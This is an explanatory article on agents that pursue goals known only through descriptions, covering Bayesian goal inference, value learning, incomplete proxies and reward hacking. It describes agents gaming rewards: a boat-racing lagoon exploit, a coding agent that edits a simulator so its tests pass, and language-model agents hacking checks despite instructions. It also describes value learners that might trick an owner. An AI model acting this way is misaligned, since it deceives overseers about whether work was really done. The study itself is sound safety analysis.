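# Agents that know their goal only through other people's descriptions

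## What it means to have only a description of the goal

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A person running an errand is an agent, and so is a robot or a program that books flights. Many agents act on behalf of somebody else and usually cannot observe the goal they should serve. They have only a description of it, such as a spoken instruction, a written specification or a scoring formula that an engineer wrote by hand. The describer is whoever supplies the description, and the true goal is what the describer actually wants to happen.

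A description can differ from the true goal because the describer forgets to mention something, gets a detail wrong, or later changes their mind. The agent cannot find the fault by studying the description more closely, because a description with a gap looks much like a complete one. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the stated objective as a proxy for an intended goal that the system never observes. The system therefore cannot detect gaps between the two, and when it exploits one, it does so without malice, by doing well on the only measure it has.

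### The storeroom

Suppose a describer tells a robot to "clear out the storeroom", which is full of boxes. The describer may want the boxes thrown away or kept somewhere else, and the phrase fits both wishes. The robot can discard the boxes or store them, and the value of the result to the describer depends on which one the describer wanted.

| Robot's action | Describer wants the boxes discarded | Describer wants the boxes stored |
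|---|---|---|
| Discard | +10 | −50 |
| Store | +6 | +10 |

The numbers are invented, but their pattern reflects which mistakes can be undone. Storing boxes that the describer wanted gone is a middling result, because the room is empty and anyone can still throw the boxes out later. Throwing out boxes that the describer wanted to keep is far worse, because nobody can recover them from the tip.

Each column of the table is a reward function, a rule that assigns every situation or action a number for how good it is. The robot knows both columns but not which one applies. This uncertainty is slightly unusual. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) observes that standard decision frameworks allow for uncertainty about facts but assume fixed values. A robot built on such a framework might be unsure how many boxes the room holds, but it would be certain what an empty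 room was worth.

The robot's belief over goals is the set of probabilities it gives to the candidates. Say it starts at 70% for discarding and 30% for storing, on the grounds that people who talk of clearing out a room often mean rubbish. It can then weight the columns by those probabilities:

- Discarding: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8
- Storing: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2

So the robot does better to store the boxes, even though it thinks the describer probably wants them discarded.

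The robot revises its belief when it gets new evidence. Suppose it sees the describer write a date on one of the boxes, and that people do this 80% of the time with boxes they mean to keep and 10% of the time with boxes they mean to throw out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation under that goal, then divides by the total. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for storing and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for discarding. The probability that the describer wants the boxes stored therefore rises from 30% to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%, even though the describer's wish hasn't changed.

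All of this fits a general model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes step-by-step choice when part of the situation is hidden. A POMDP has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward function. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) In the storeroom, the state consists of the position of the boxes, which the robot can see, and the describer's wish, which it cannot. The robot can still discard after storing, but no action reverses discarding.

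The robot also gets no running score. If it saw a score after each box, it could tell from the first box it discarded which column applied, though too late for that box.

### Three things that may be hidden

Saying that an agent does not know the goal can mean that it does not know what the goal is, whether it has already reached the goal, or whether the goal has changed since it last had evidence.

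*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) models a person and a computer assistant who take turns acting. Both see the full state of the world, and the person's goal is the only thing the assistant cannot observe. The paper suggests treating this as a collection of ordinary decision problems that share the same states. At the start of each episode, the assistant is placed in one of these problems and cannot tell which. In the storeroom example, the problems would be two identical rooms with different payoffs.

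An agent can also be certain what the describer wants without knowing whether it has achieved it. The robot may know that every box should go into storage but be unable to see whether one remains behind the shelving or whether the van reached the depot. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) reviews the tasks used to test agents built on language models. In most of the environments it covers, the agent must take a dedicated final action to declare that it has finished. Some environments register success automatically when the agent reaches a goal state, which Hartmann and Koller consider a simplification because the agent never has to recognise completion itself.

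The survey formally defines a task as a POMDP together with a goal specification in words, which makes it a counterpart to Fern and Tadepalli's model. The agent has the specification, and anything hidden from it is in the world. Some specifications describe the end state directly, such as an instruction to get a green triangle to the west of a red circle. Others give only a condition that the end state must meet. For example, an agent asked for a Spotify playlist with enough songs for the whole of today's workout has to find out more before it knows which playlists would count. This differs from not knowing the goal, because the user's wish is definite and the agent lacks a fact, the length of the workout, which it may be able to look up without learning anything new about the user's preferences.

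Finally, the goal may change. The describer may want the boxes thrown away on Monday, then hear on Tuesday that an auditor is coming and want them kept. A robot that interpreted Monday's instruction correctly now has the wrong goal. Fern and Tadepalli exclude this case by assuming that the goal stays constant throughout an episode, which lets the assistant treat old evidence as just as informative as new evidence. However, a new message does not always mean a new goal, since the describer may only be correcting a badly worded instruction.

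The robot needs different information to resolve each of these doubts. If it asks "Do you want to keep these?" and the describer says yes, the robot has learned what the goal is. It still knows nothing about the box behind the shelving, and the answer may be out of date by Thursday.

### From hidden goals to value learners

Fern and Tadepalli built on earlier practical work by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* noted the interest in assistants for uses ranging from organising office workers' tasks to helping people with dementia, and proposed a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's unobserved goal. In one test case, a person walks through a grid of rooms toward a destination, and the assistant acts as a doorman, saving the person effort by opening the right doors. In another, a computer user looks for a folder, and the assistant offers a few shortcuts.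 The reward in these models depends on the goal as well as on the state and the action, so opening a given door has positive value if the person is heading that way and zero or negative value if not.

The assistant in such a model can ask the person, act on the most likely goal, or look for an action that helps under many goals at once. Storing the boxes helps under many goals, which is why it did best in the calculation above. Fern and Tadepalli also assume that the assistant has a model of how the person behaves under each goal. Without one, the assistant could not use the person's steps down the corridor as evidence of where they were going.

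A more general version came from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey was concerned with artificial agents of any kind, including very capable ones, and his proposal was to stop giving the agent a single utility function (a rule that scores whole outcomes or histories). The agent instead has a pool of possible utility functions, and weights each by the probability that it is the right one given everything the agent has seen and done. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the idea in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later adapted from Dewey. The estimated value of a possible world *w* is

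Û(*w*) = Σ U(*w*) × P(U is the correct utility function | *w*),

where the sum runs over every utility function U in the pool. An agent that is 3% confident in one function and 17% confident in another adds 0.03 of the first to 0.17 of the second, and so on through the list. The storeroom calculation was a sum of this kind with two entries.

The formula needs something to make one utility function "correct", and Bostrom calls this the value criterion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines that someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. The AI has not read the paper, but it can guess at the values, and Petersen explains that its guesses can change in content and confidence as it learns about the writer. Even while uncertain, the AI would think it fairly probable that harming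 people violates those values, so it would have little incentive to harm anyone.

Petersen lists several drawbacks of the proposal. Bostrom concedes that the full calculation is wildly intractable. Much of the difficulty also shifts to specifying the value criterion in a form that a machine can use. A participant in *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, asked a more basic question, which was why we should expect the pool to contain an adequate utility function at all. For example, the table has no column for giving the boxes to charity, and no amount of evidence about discarding and storing will add one, even if charity is what the describer wanted.

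### Wanting what the describer wants

Two robots are told to clear out the storeroom. The literal robot's goal is to get the boxes into the rubbish, because that is how its designers translated the instruction. The deferring robot's goal is to bring about whatever the describer wants. (A robot "wants" its goal only in Petersen's functional sense, meaning that it uses what it observes to select actions that bring the goal about.) If the describer wants the boxes discarded, the two robots may behave identically.

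They behave differently once they see the describer writing a date on a box. The literal robot can infer from this, perhaps with certainty, that the describer wants the boxes kept, but it will still throw them out because its score does not depend on the describer's wishes. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, draws an analogy with biology. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Understanding an intention does not give an agent a motive to act on it, so making the literal robot cleverer would not help.

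The two robots also differ in what they can gain from learning more. The literal robot gets the full +10 by its own score for discarding the boxes, and nothing it could discover about the describer would raise that. It has reason to learn where the bins are, but not what the boxes mean to anybody. The deferring robot, split 70% to 30% on what the describer wants, expects 7.2 from storing the boxes at once. If it could find out the describer's wish first, it would get +10 either way, so it has a reason to keep learning about the goal, worth 2.8.

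This holds only if the robot judges a plan by the belief it will have once the evidence is in. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay that explains Dewey's agent with the example of a sandwich-delivery drone, says that the drone must evaluate actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. If the deferring robot instead scored every future outcome by its present 70/30 average, discarding would be worth −8 and storing 7.2 whatever was on the boxes' labels, and the robot would have no reason to read them.

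Petersen asks whether an agent can learn a final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake. Learning means correcting errors, and an error can only be judged against a standard. If an agent revises its supposed final goal to meet some further standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along. Bostrom accepts this. The value learner's final goal stays fixed, and learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". The agent still has something to learn because its goal is opaque to it. Petersen compares this to Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*, who may have replaced the goal of hoarding wealth with that of spreading cheer, or may have wanted happiness from the start and been mistaken about what it consisted of.

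A deferring robot must also treat the describer's words as evidence of the goal, not as the goal itself. The notes in *Superintelligence 21* imagine an owner who keeps calling an AI's actions "friendly". A system that learns from reward might come to value hearing the word, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence, which a trick would only make less reliable. One participant objected that the machine only ever receives labels, so it cannot tell a label from the truth and will learn to produce labels. The reply was that this depends on how the machine models cause and effect. If, in its model, the owner says "friendly" *because* an action was good, forcing the owner to say it does not make the action good. That seems right, but it leaves open how a designer would make sure that a trained system ends up with that causal model.

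A related danger remains even when the agent has the right kind of goal. Petersen calls it "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts its view of what it should want until the goal is easy to satisfy. He cites Everitt and Hutter's result that one type of standard value learner, which learns its utility function from rewards, has an incentive to steer its evidence toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy. They offer a fix but have doubts about how general it is. The problem doesn't show up in the storeroom example, because the highest payoff in both columns is +10 and the robot gains nothing by coming to believe in one of them. Correct Bayesian updating would also protect the robot, because if it expects evidence to push its belief one way, it should already have moved the belief. The problem arises when a robot can slant the evidence and then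 fails to correct for the slant.

"Whatever the describer wants" doesn't specify when. The description in Bostrom's sealed envelope is fixed, but a describer's wants can change. Suppose the describer wants something different on Tuesday because an auditor is coming. A robot whose goal is what the describer wanted on Monday still has reason to work out what that was, but no reason to care about the change. A robot whose goal is what the describer wants at each moment will follow the change. It may also do better if the describer comes to want something easy, so it has a stake in what the describer wants next.

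## What happens when the description is treated as the goal

The literal robot throws the boxes out, and it is right seven times in ten if the starting belief is accurate. In the other three cases it loses 50. A single irreversible action is enough to cause that loss, even if the robot isn't clever. The loss can't exceed 50 because the robot has only two possible actions. A robot with many more options, and more power to pursue them, can end up much further from what the describer wants. How far depends partly on what is wrong with the description.

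### Leaving something out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then starved because his food did too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the story to introduce a model of incomplete goals. In the model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of these L attributes. The robot then keeps raising the proxy's value in small steps, through any states that the resource limit allows.

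Suppose the robot has 100 minutes a day for the storeroom, and spends x1 minutes moving boxes and x2 minutes packing them so that nothing breaks. The describer's utility is ln(x1) + ln(x2), where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra minute on either job is worth less the more time the robot already spends on it. The robot starts with 20 minutes of moving and 80 of packing. Because the instruction "clear out the storeroom" covers only the moving, the robot shifts time from packing to moving.

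| Minutes moving | Minutes packing | Describer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The shift toward moving helps the describer at first, and leaves them no worse off than at the start until the robot reaches 80 minutes of moving. By the last row, the robot spends 0.6 seconds a day on packing, and the describer's utility would keep falling without limit as that time shrank further. The robot's own score, the minutes of moving, increases with each row, so it doesn't show when the describer's utility begins to fall.

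Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles at one state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could score higher by lowering a missing attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unbounded. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which means, loosely, that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually drive utility down to any level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. If the set is not compact for some level, the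 robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, which the logarithm has. (The storeroom example shows the mechanism but is not strictly a case of the theorem, because the theorem requires a utility for every value of each attribute and the logarithm has no value at zero or below.) The example also shows why the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose a house rule makes the robot spend at least 30 minutes a day on packing. The robot then ends at 70 and 30, with a utility of 7.65, and the describer is better off than at the start even though the instruction left packing out. With a minimum of 10 minutes, the utility ends at 6.80 and the describer is worse off. So an incomplete description can be good enough if something else protects what it omits.

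A proxy can also be good enough if the robot stops optimizing it early. The theorem concerns a robot that optimizes its proxy as far as it can, and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, for example, a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy contains only two of the four. In their calculations, utility rises at first and later falls below its starting point, whichever two the proxy contains.

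Their first remedy is to hold fixed the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy matches the person's utility for the attributes it does cover, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. The remedy can also leave little room for improvement. If packing has to stay at 80 minutes, the storeroom robot has no extra time for moving.

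The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck a missing attribute at once for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up a missing attribute only when the proxy gains from it. The person can then choose a proxy made of the attributes where a small increase adds the most utility, and utility is sure to improve as long as the state stays within some distance of the current one. At 20 minutes of moving and 80 of packing, an extra minute of moving is worth about 0.05 and an extra minute of packing about 0.0125, so an instruction that mentions only moving is right for now. At 50 and 50, an extra minute of either is worth the same, and the person should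 stop the robot or change the instruction. This works only if the robot changes things slowly enough for the person to react and leaves the person able to change the proxy.

The two remedies work best together. If the person repeatedly names the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, while the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best feasible state. The person never has to write down the whole goal, but does have to know which attributes matter most at each step. The robot has to satisfy the assumptions of both remedies.

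### Choosing the highest score

A description can cover everything and still be wrong by a random amount. Suppose the describer scores plans for the storeroom, and each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a plan that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half the score.

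The errors average zero across all the plans, but not for the plan the robot picks. A plan can score highest because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, and for most winners, both are partly responsible. With 10 plans, the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is worth about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, it scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3.

With errors like these, the describer still gains when the robot compares more plans, so a rough description stays useful however many it compares. The harm comes from treating a plan's score as its true value. A plan that scores 3 and uses resources worth 2 appears to gain 1, but on average it loses 0.5. The same mistake can lead the robot to choose the wrong plan when some scores are more reliable than others. A plan that scores 2 with an error half as large (a standard deviation of 0.5) is worth 1.6 on average, which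 is more than the plan that scored 3 is worth.

Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but far more common than under the bell curve, are worse. Suppose true values stay normal but the errors follow the standard Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump in the middle and much fatter tails. Plans that score 3 now have an average true value of about 0.7, those that score 10 about 0.2, and those that score 100 about 0.02. A true value of 10 practically never occurs, while an error of 10 is only uncommon, so an enormous score is evidence of an enormous error and gives almost no information about the plan. As a robot searches more widely, it finds plans with higher scores, but past a certain point those plans are worse.

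How much of a high score is real depends on whether the plans' true values or the errors in scoring them have the heavier tail. If a few plans really are outstanding and the errors are normally distributed, nearly all of a score of 100 reflects the plan's true value, and picking the top score is sensible.

An agent can respond by trusting doubtful scores less. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, objects to the common practice of treating a reward estimated from inconsistent human ratings as the truth. Singha's method gives a reward less weight where several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree, or where the human raters disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while doing badly by the true goal. However, the raters were simulated, and the method assumes that disagreement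 is greatest where the proxy is most wrong. That assumption can fail when raters see only part of the outcome. Three people who look at the empty floor and never open a box would agree that the job was done well, even if the crockery inside the boxes was broken.

### When the score is wrong in particular places

A faulty sensor makes the same error each time in the same place, and an agent can find that place and stay there. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying to collect as much reward as it can. It describes a real case in which an agent in a boat-racing game found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring highly while losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in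 the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent observes that reward only after it passes through a corruption function, which can differ from state to state. In most states the function may leave the reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent's task is to collect true reward, but it has data only on observed reward.

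If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues show this using regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it could have if it had known the facts from the start. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus the original and the corruption is changed so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

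An agent therefore needs some assumption about how the errors arise. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee that certain states, such as those inside the laboratory, are not corrupt, and that at most *q* of the remaining states are. They prove that even under these assumptions, an agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can still do almost as badly as possible.

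Evidence gathered in other states helps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, with the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues examine agents that can learn about one state while in another, for instance from stories about how people behave, or from a supervisor who gives the true reward of some states. A short circuit in the shower doesn't affect a story about showers. If at most *q* states are corrupt and the agent gets reports about the shower in more than 2*q* different states, the accurate reports must outnumber the false ones. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors. Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence about the situations its designer had in mind, also doesn't treat the stated rewards as final.

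But extra evidence can also introduce errors. An agent that infers a goal by watching a person may consistently misread one of the person's actions and conclude that some state is much more desirable than it is. More observations of the same action would only make the agent more confident in that conclusion.

Everitt and colleagues also consider weakening the optimisation through quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random from the better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 1% of states are corrupt and all of them show the maximum reward, which few uncorrupted states reach. An agent that seeks the highest reading will probably end up in a corrupt state. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% will do so about one time in ten. It gives up some reward by doing this, and the method works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. An agent that moved at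 random would seldom spend long in the shower, so here too the error in the description does harm mainly because the agent is good at finding it.

### How much a safe description has to contain

High regret does not by itself mean harm, because an agent may do some good and still fall far short of the best possible agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticize much of the theory on this point in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and propose two other points of comparison. The baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They measure catastrophe by the share of the gap between these two values that the agent destroys. In their small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed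 half the gap. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three authors use a similar scale to ask how much information a description must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider only "consequentialist" objectives, meaning those that score outcomes alone. Their argument doesn't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate people. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about that environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

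Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between two reference points. The higher point is the best result an agent could get with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They picture a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, doing nothing useful but leaving the world much as it was. The lower point is the result of pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which they expect to be far worse than lying on the floor.

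Their first theorem says that a proxy which keeps the agent above the threshold must carry at least this many bits of information about the designer's true reward:

(1 / *p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, here the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half that value's standard deviation. *D* grows as the second quantity approaches zero.

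The designer needs information to identify a safe outcome. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, they also need alternatives, as in a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million of them.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces power cuts by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this failure after thinking of it, but there are too many possible failures to list. An outcome in this setting is an entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome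 could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes to be specified.

That figure depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated goal yields 0.01, *D* is only about 2.3 bits. Even if the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the bound is then 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, the size of an ordinary file. *D* grows logarithmically as the value of an unrelated goal approaches zero, so it reaches terabytes only if that value is almost unimaginably small.

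The first theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so when the agent learns that one outcome is good, it learns nothing about any other, however similar. But real descriptions cover many outcomes at once, as "Don't break anything" does. Marklund and colleagues therefore offer a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are. They argue that a group may be no easier to attain than a single outcome, and show this for the case where the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This looks like the weakest step, because a group can be much easier to attain than any one of its members. "All the boxes are intact" describes an enormous group, and a competent robot could reach some member of it in almost any storeroom, so 1/*p* for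 that group would be close to 1. The researchers leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

According to the argument, the danger comes from competence. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the theorem's conditions, and so is a robot too weak to find the extreme strategies that happen to score well on the proxy. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, adds that limited capability can be useful as well as safe. However few bits the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure lets the agent do better than an uninformed one. The pressure setting controls how far the agent may depart from the uninformed policies, and the result requires that some of those policies be better than others in practice. The theorem shows that a suitable setting exists but gives no way to find it, and the gain could be very small. In the storeroom,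 the same pattern appeared in the move from 20 minutes to 50.

The theorems cover goals that stay fixed once the agent starts to learn. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better if it kept learning what the designer wants while it worked, but they leave open when that would be enough. They also leave open whether the argument covers systems that are trained for a limited time and then frozen, since these do not explicitly maximise anything when in use. The argument would apply to the literal robot if it were capable enough, but not to the deferring robot.

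### Prompts

Users usually describe their goals to a language-model agent in a prompt. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, argue that a prompt is related to the user's intent as a proxy reward is to the true reward. They call the prompt a "lossy projection" of the intent. It omits requirements the user took for granted and alternatives the user rejected without writing down why. On this view, an agent that follows the prompt to the letter but violates the intent has hacked its reward. In their examples, an agent asked to "make it fast" may write fast code that is impossible to maintain, and an agent asked to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line but check nothing.

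The comparison between prompts and training proxies is an analogy, so none of the theorems above automatically applies to prompts. In training, the proxy is a number that an algorithm tries to increase. A prompt has no number attached, and a language model can interpret it using what it has learned about what people normally mean. The kind of pressure the theorems assume appears when the agent also has something to pass, such as a set of automatic tests, and can keep trying until it does. A rough prompt is good enough for a simple request that the agent reads as most people would.

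Belenky and colleagues point to 2,243 recorded runs in which agents passed the checks without really doing the task. The runs come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Its creators got these hacks by adding text to the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the runs show that the checks were easy to fool, but not how often agents would fool them without encouragement.

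Adding the missing requirement to the prompt can reduce reward hacking, but it doesn't always prevent it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports a test in which agents were explicitly told to avoid any approach that passes the evaluation without a correct and general solution, and to leave the task unfinished if they couldn't pass with such a solution. Most of the eight models hacked less, but six still hacked sometimes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used puzzle games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with deliberate loopholes. Models sometimes used the loopholes even when the prompt forbade hacking, though each model played only ten games per condition.

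These results don't fit the analogy very well. Once the prompt forbids the loophole, an agent that uses it is disobeying the prompt as well as the user, so excessive literalness cannot explain its behavior. The agent may instead be acting on a tendency, learned in training, to seek passing scores. If so, a more complete prompt would only partly help, because the agent is not treating the prompt as its goal.

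## Acting on a probability distribution over possible goals

An agent can act on its probability distribution over possible goals, as the storeroom robot did at the start, instead of treating the description as its goal. In Fern and Tadepalli's hidden-goal decision process, the agent sees everything except the person's goal.

The agent repeats one cycle. It begins with a prior, which is its belief before the latest evidence. It then observes something, such as an instruction or a step that the person takes, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

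*b*′(*g*) ∝ *b*(*g*) × P(evidence | *g*).

Here *b*(*g*) is the prior probability of goal *g*, P(evidence | *g*) is the probability of seeing that evidence if *g* is the true goal, and *b*′(*g*) is the new belief. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each value must still be divided by the total to give a probability. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected value under the new belief, sees what happens, and repeats the update with that belief as its prior.

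### The most probable goal and the best action

In the opening example the robot simply started at 70% for discarding. It can derive a figure like that from what it knew before anyone spoke and from how people talk. Suppose people in this building usually want old boxes kept, so the prior is 0.4 for discarding and 0.6 for storing. Somebody who wants boxes discarded says "clear out" with probability 0.6. Somebody who wants them stored says it with probability 0.2, because "pack up" or "move" would be more natural. (Where such probabilities come from is a problem in its own right.)

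| Goal | Prior | Chance of "clear out" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 2/3 |
| Store | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 1/3 |

The instruction reverses the robot's view of which goal is more likely. The payoffs then give:

- Discarding: 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−50) = −10
- Storing: 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 10 = 7.33

If the robot acts only on the most probable goal, it throws the boxes out, for an expected loss of 10. Weighing both goals leads it to store them instead, for an expected gain of 7.33. Discarding becomes the better choice only when the probability that the describer wants the boxes gone exceeds 93.75%. Reaching that level would take further evidence that is more than 7.5 times as likely under that goal as under the other.

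An agent can avoid betting on the wrong goal by waiting until it is nearly certain of one before it helps. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this predict-then-act in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, and they object that the robot does too little in the meantime. In one experiment, people used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a bite of food on a plate. A predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and helped only 31% of the time. Their alternative turned the fork the right way and moved toward all the bites at once while it was still unsure which one the person wanted. People finished faster and used the joystick less, and they preferred this system for feeding, though not for a simpler grasping task. Results were more mixed in a gift-wrapping task. People spent less time idle and less time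 in collision with the robot, but predict-then-act sometimes finished sooner because it could use a better motion planner once it was sure of the goal.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to housework in a simulated home with several hundred possible goals. The helper watches a person work and keeps 20 guesses at a time, each a goal and a predicted plan for reaching it. It drops a guess when the person does something that isn't in the predicted plan. It looks for small steps that many of the remaining guesses share, and scores each step by how likely the person is to need it and how much time it would save, minus the effort and disorder it would cause. In one case the helper knew the person was laying a table but not which table, so it handed them the plates. It also put back objects it had picked up but turned out not to need.

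This helper saved more time than one that always acted on the single most probable goal. It also did much better than one that looked for steps useful under randomly chosen goals and ignored what the person was doing. So choosing actions that suit many goals is not enough, and the agent still has to narrow down the possible goals. In a trial with 10 people, the methods Puig and colleagues tested ranked in the same order as they had with a simulated person.

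### Averaging the value of each action

The storeroom has one decision, so the robot can compare two sums. A longer task is harder, because the value of an action now depends on what the agent will do later, which depends on what it will have learned by then. Javdani and colleagues use a shortcut called QMDP. Let *Q_g*(*x*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *x* and then acting perfectly, if the goal is *g* and the agent knows it. QMDP scores each action by the average of these values:

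*Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) × *Q_g*(*x*, *a*).

Each *Q_g* comes from an ordinary planning problem with nothing hidden, and averaging them is quick. The robot arm could choose a new movement 50 times a second.

The QMDP shortcut swaps the order of averaging and taking the maximum. A robot that must choose before learning the goal averages each action's value over the possible goals and takes the highest average, which is 7.33. If it will learn the goal first, it can take the best action for whichever goal turns out to be correct, so its expected value is the average of those best values, which is 10. QMDP uses the second calculation for everything after the next action, which amounts to assuming that the robot will know the goal by then. It therefore overestimates future value whenever the uncertainty persists. It also assigns no value to gathering information, because it assumes the robot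 will get that information whatever it does.

Suppose the robot can read the labels on the boxes, which reduces its reward by 1 and reveals the describer's wish, or wait for a minute, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and reveals nothing. QMDP values reading at 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting at 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so the robot waits. Its belief is the same a minute later, so it would keep waiting forever. The correct value of waiting is 8.9, because the robot would still have to read the labels afterwards.

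Javdani and colleagues argue that this flaw does little harm with a joystick, since the person keeps moving it and evidence arrives whether or not the robot seeks it. They even consider it an advantage that the robot never puts the person in an awkward position just to see what they will do. A describer who gives one instruction and leaves doesn't provide this continuing evidence, so the robot has to consider whether asking for more is worthwhile.

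An agent could also draw one goal at random according to its belief and follow the best plan for that goal. In the storeroom, this robot would discard the boxes two-thirds of the time, for an expected value of −4.22. That is better than always acting on the most probable goal, but much worse than averaging.

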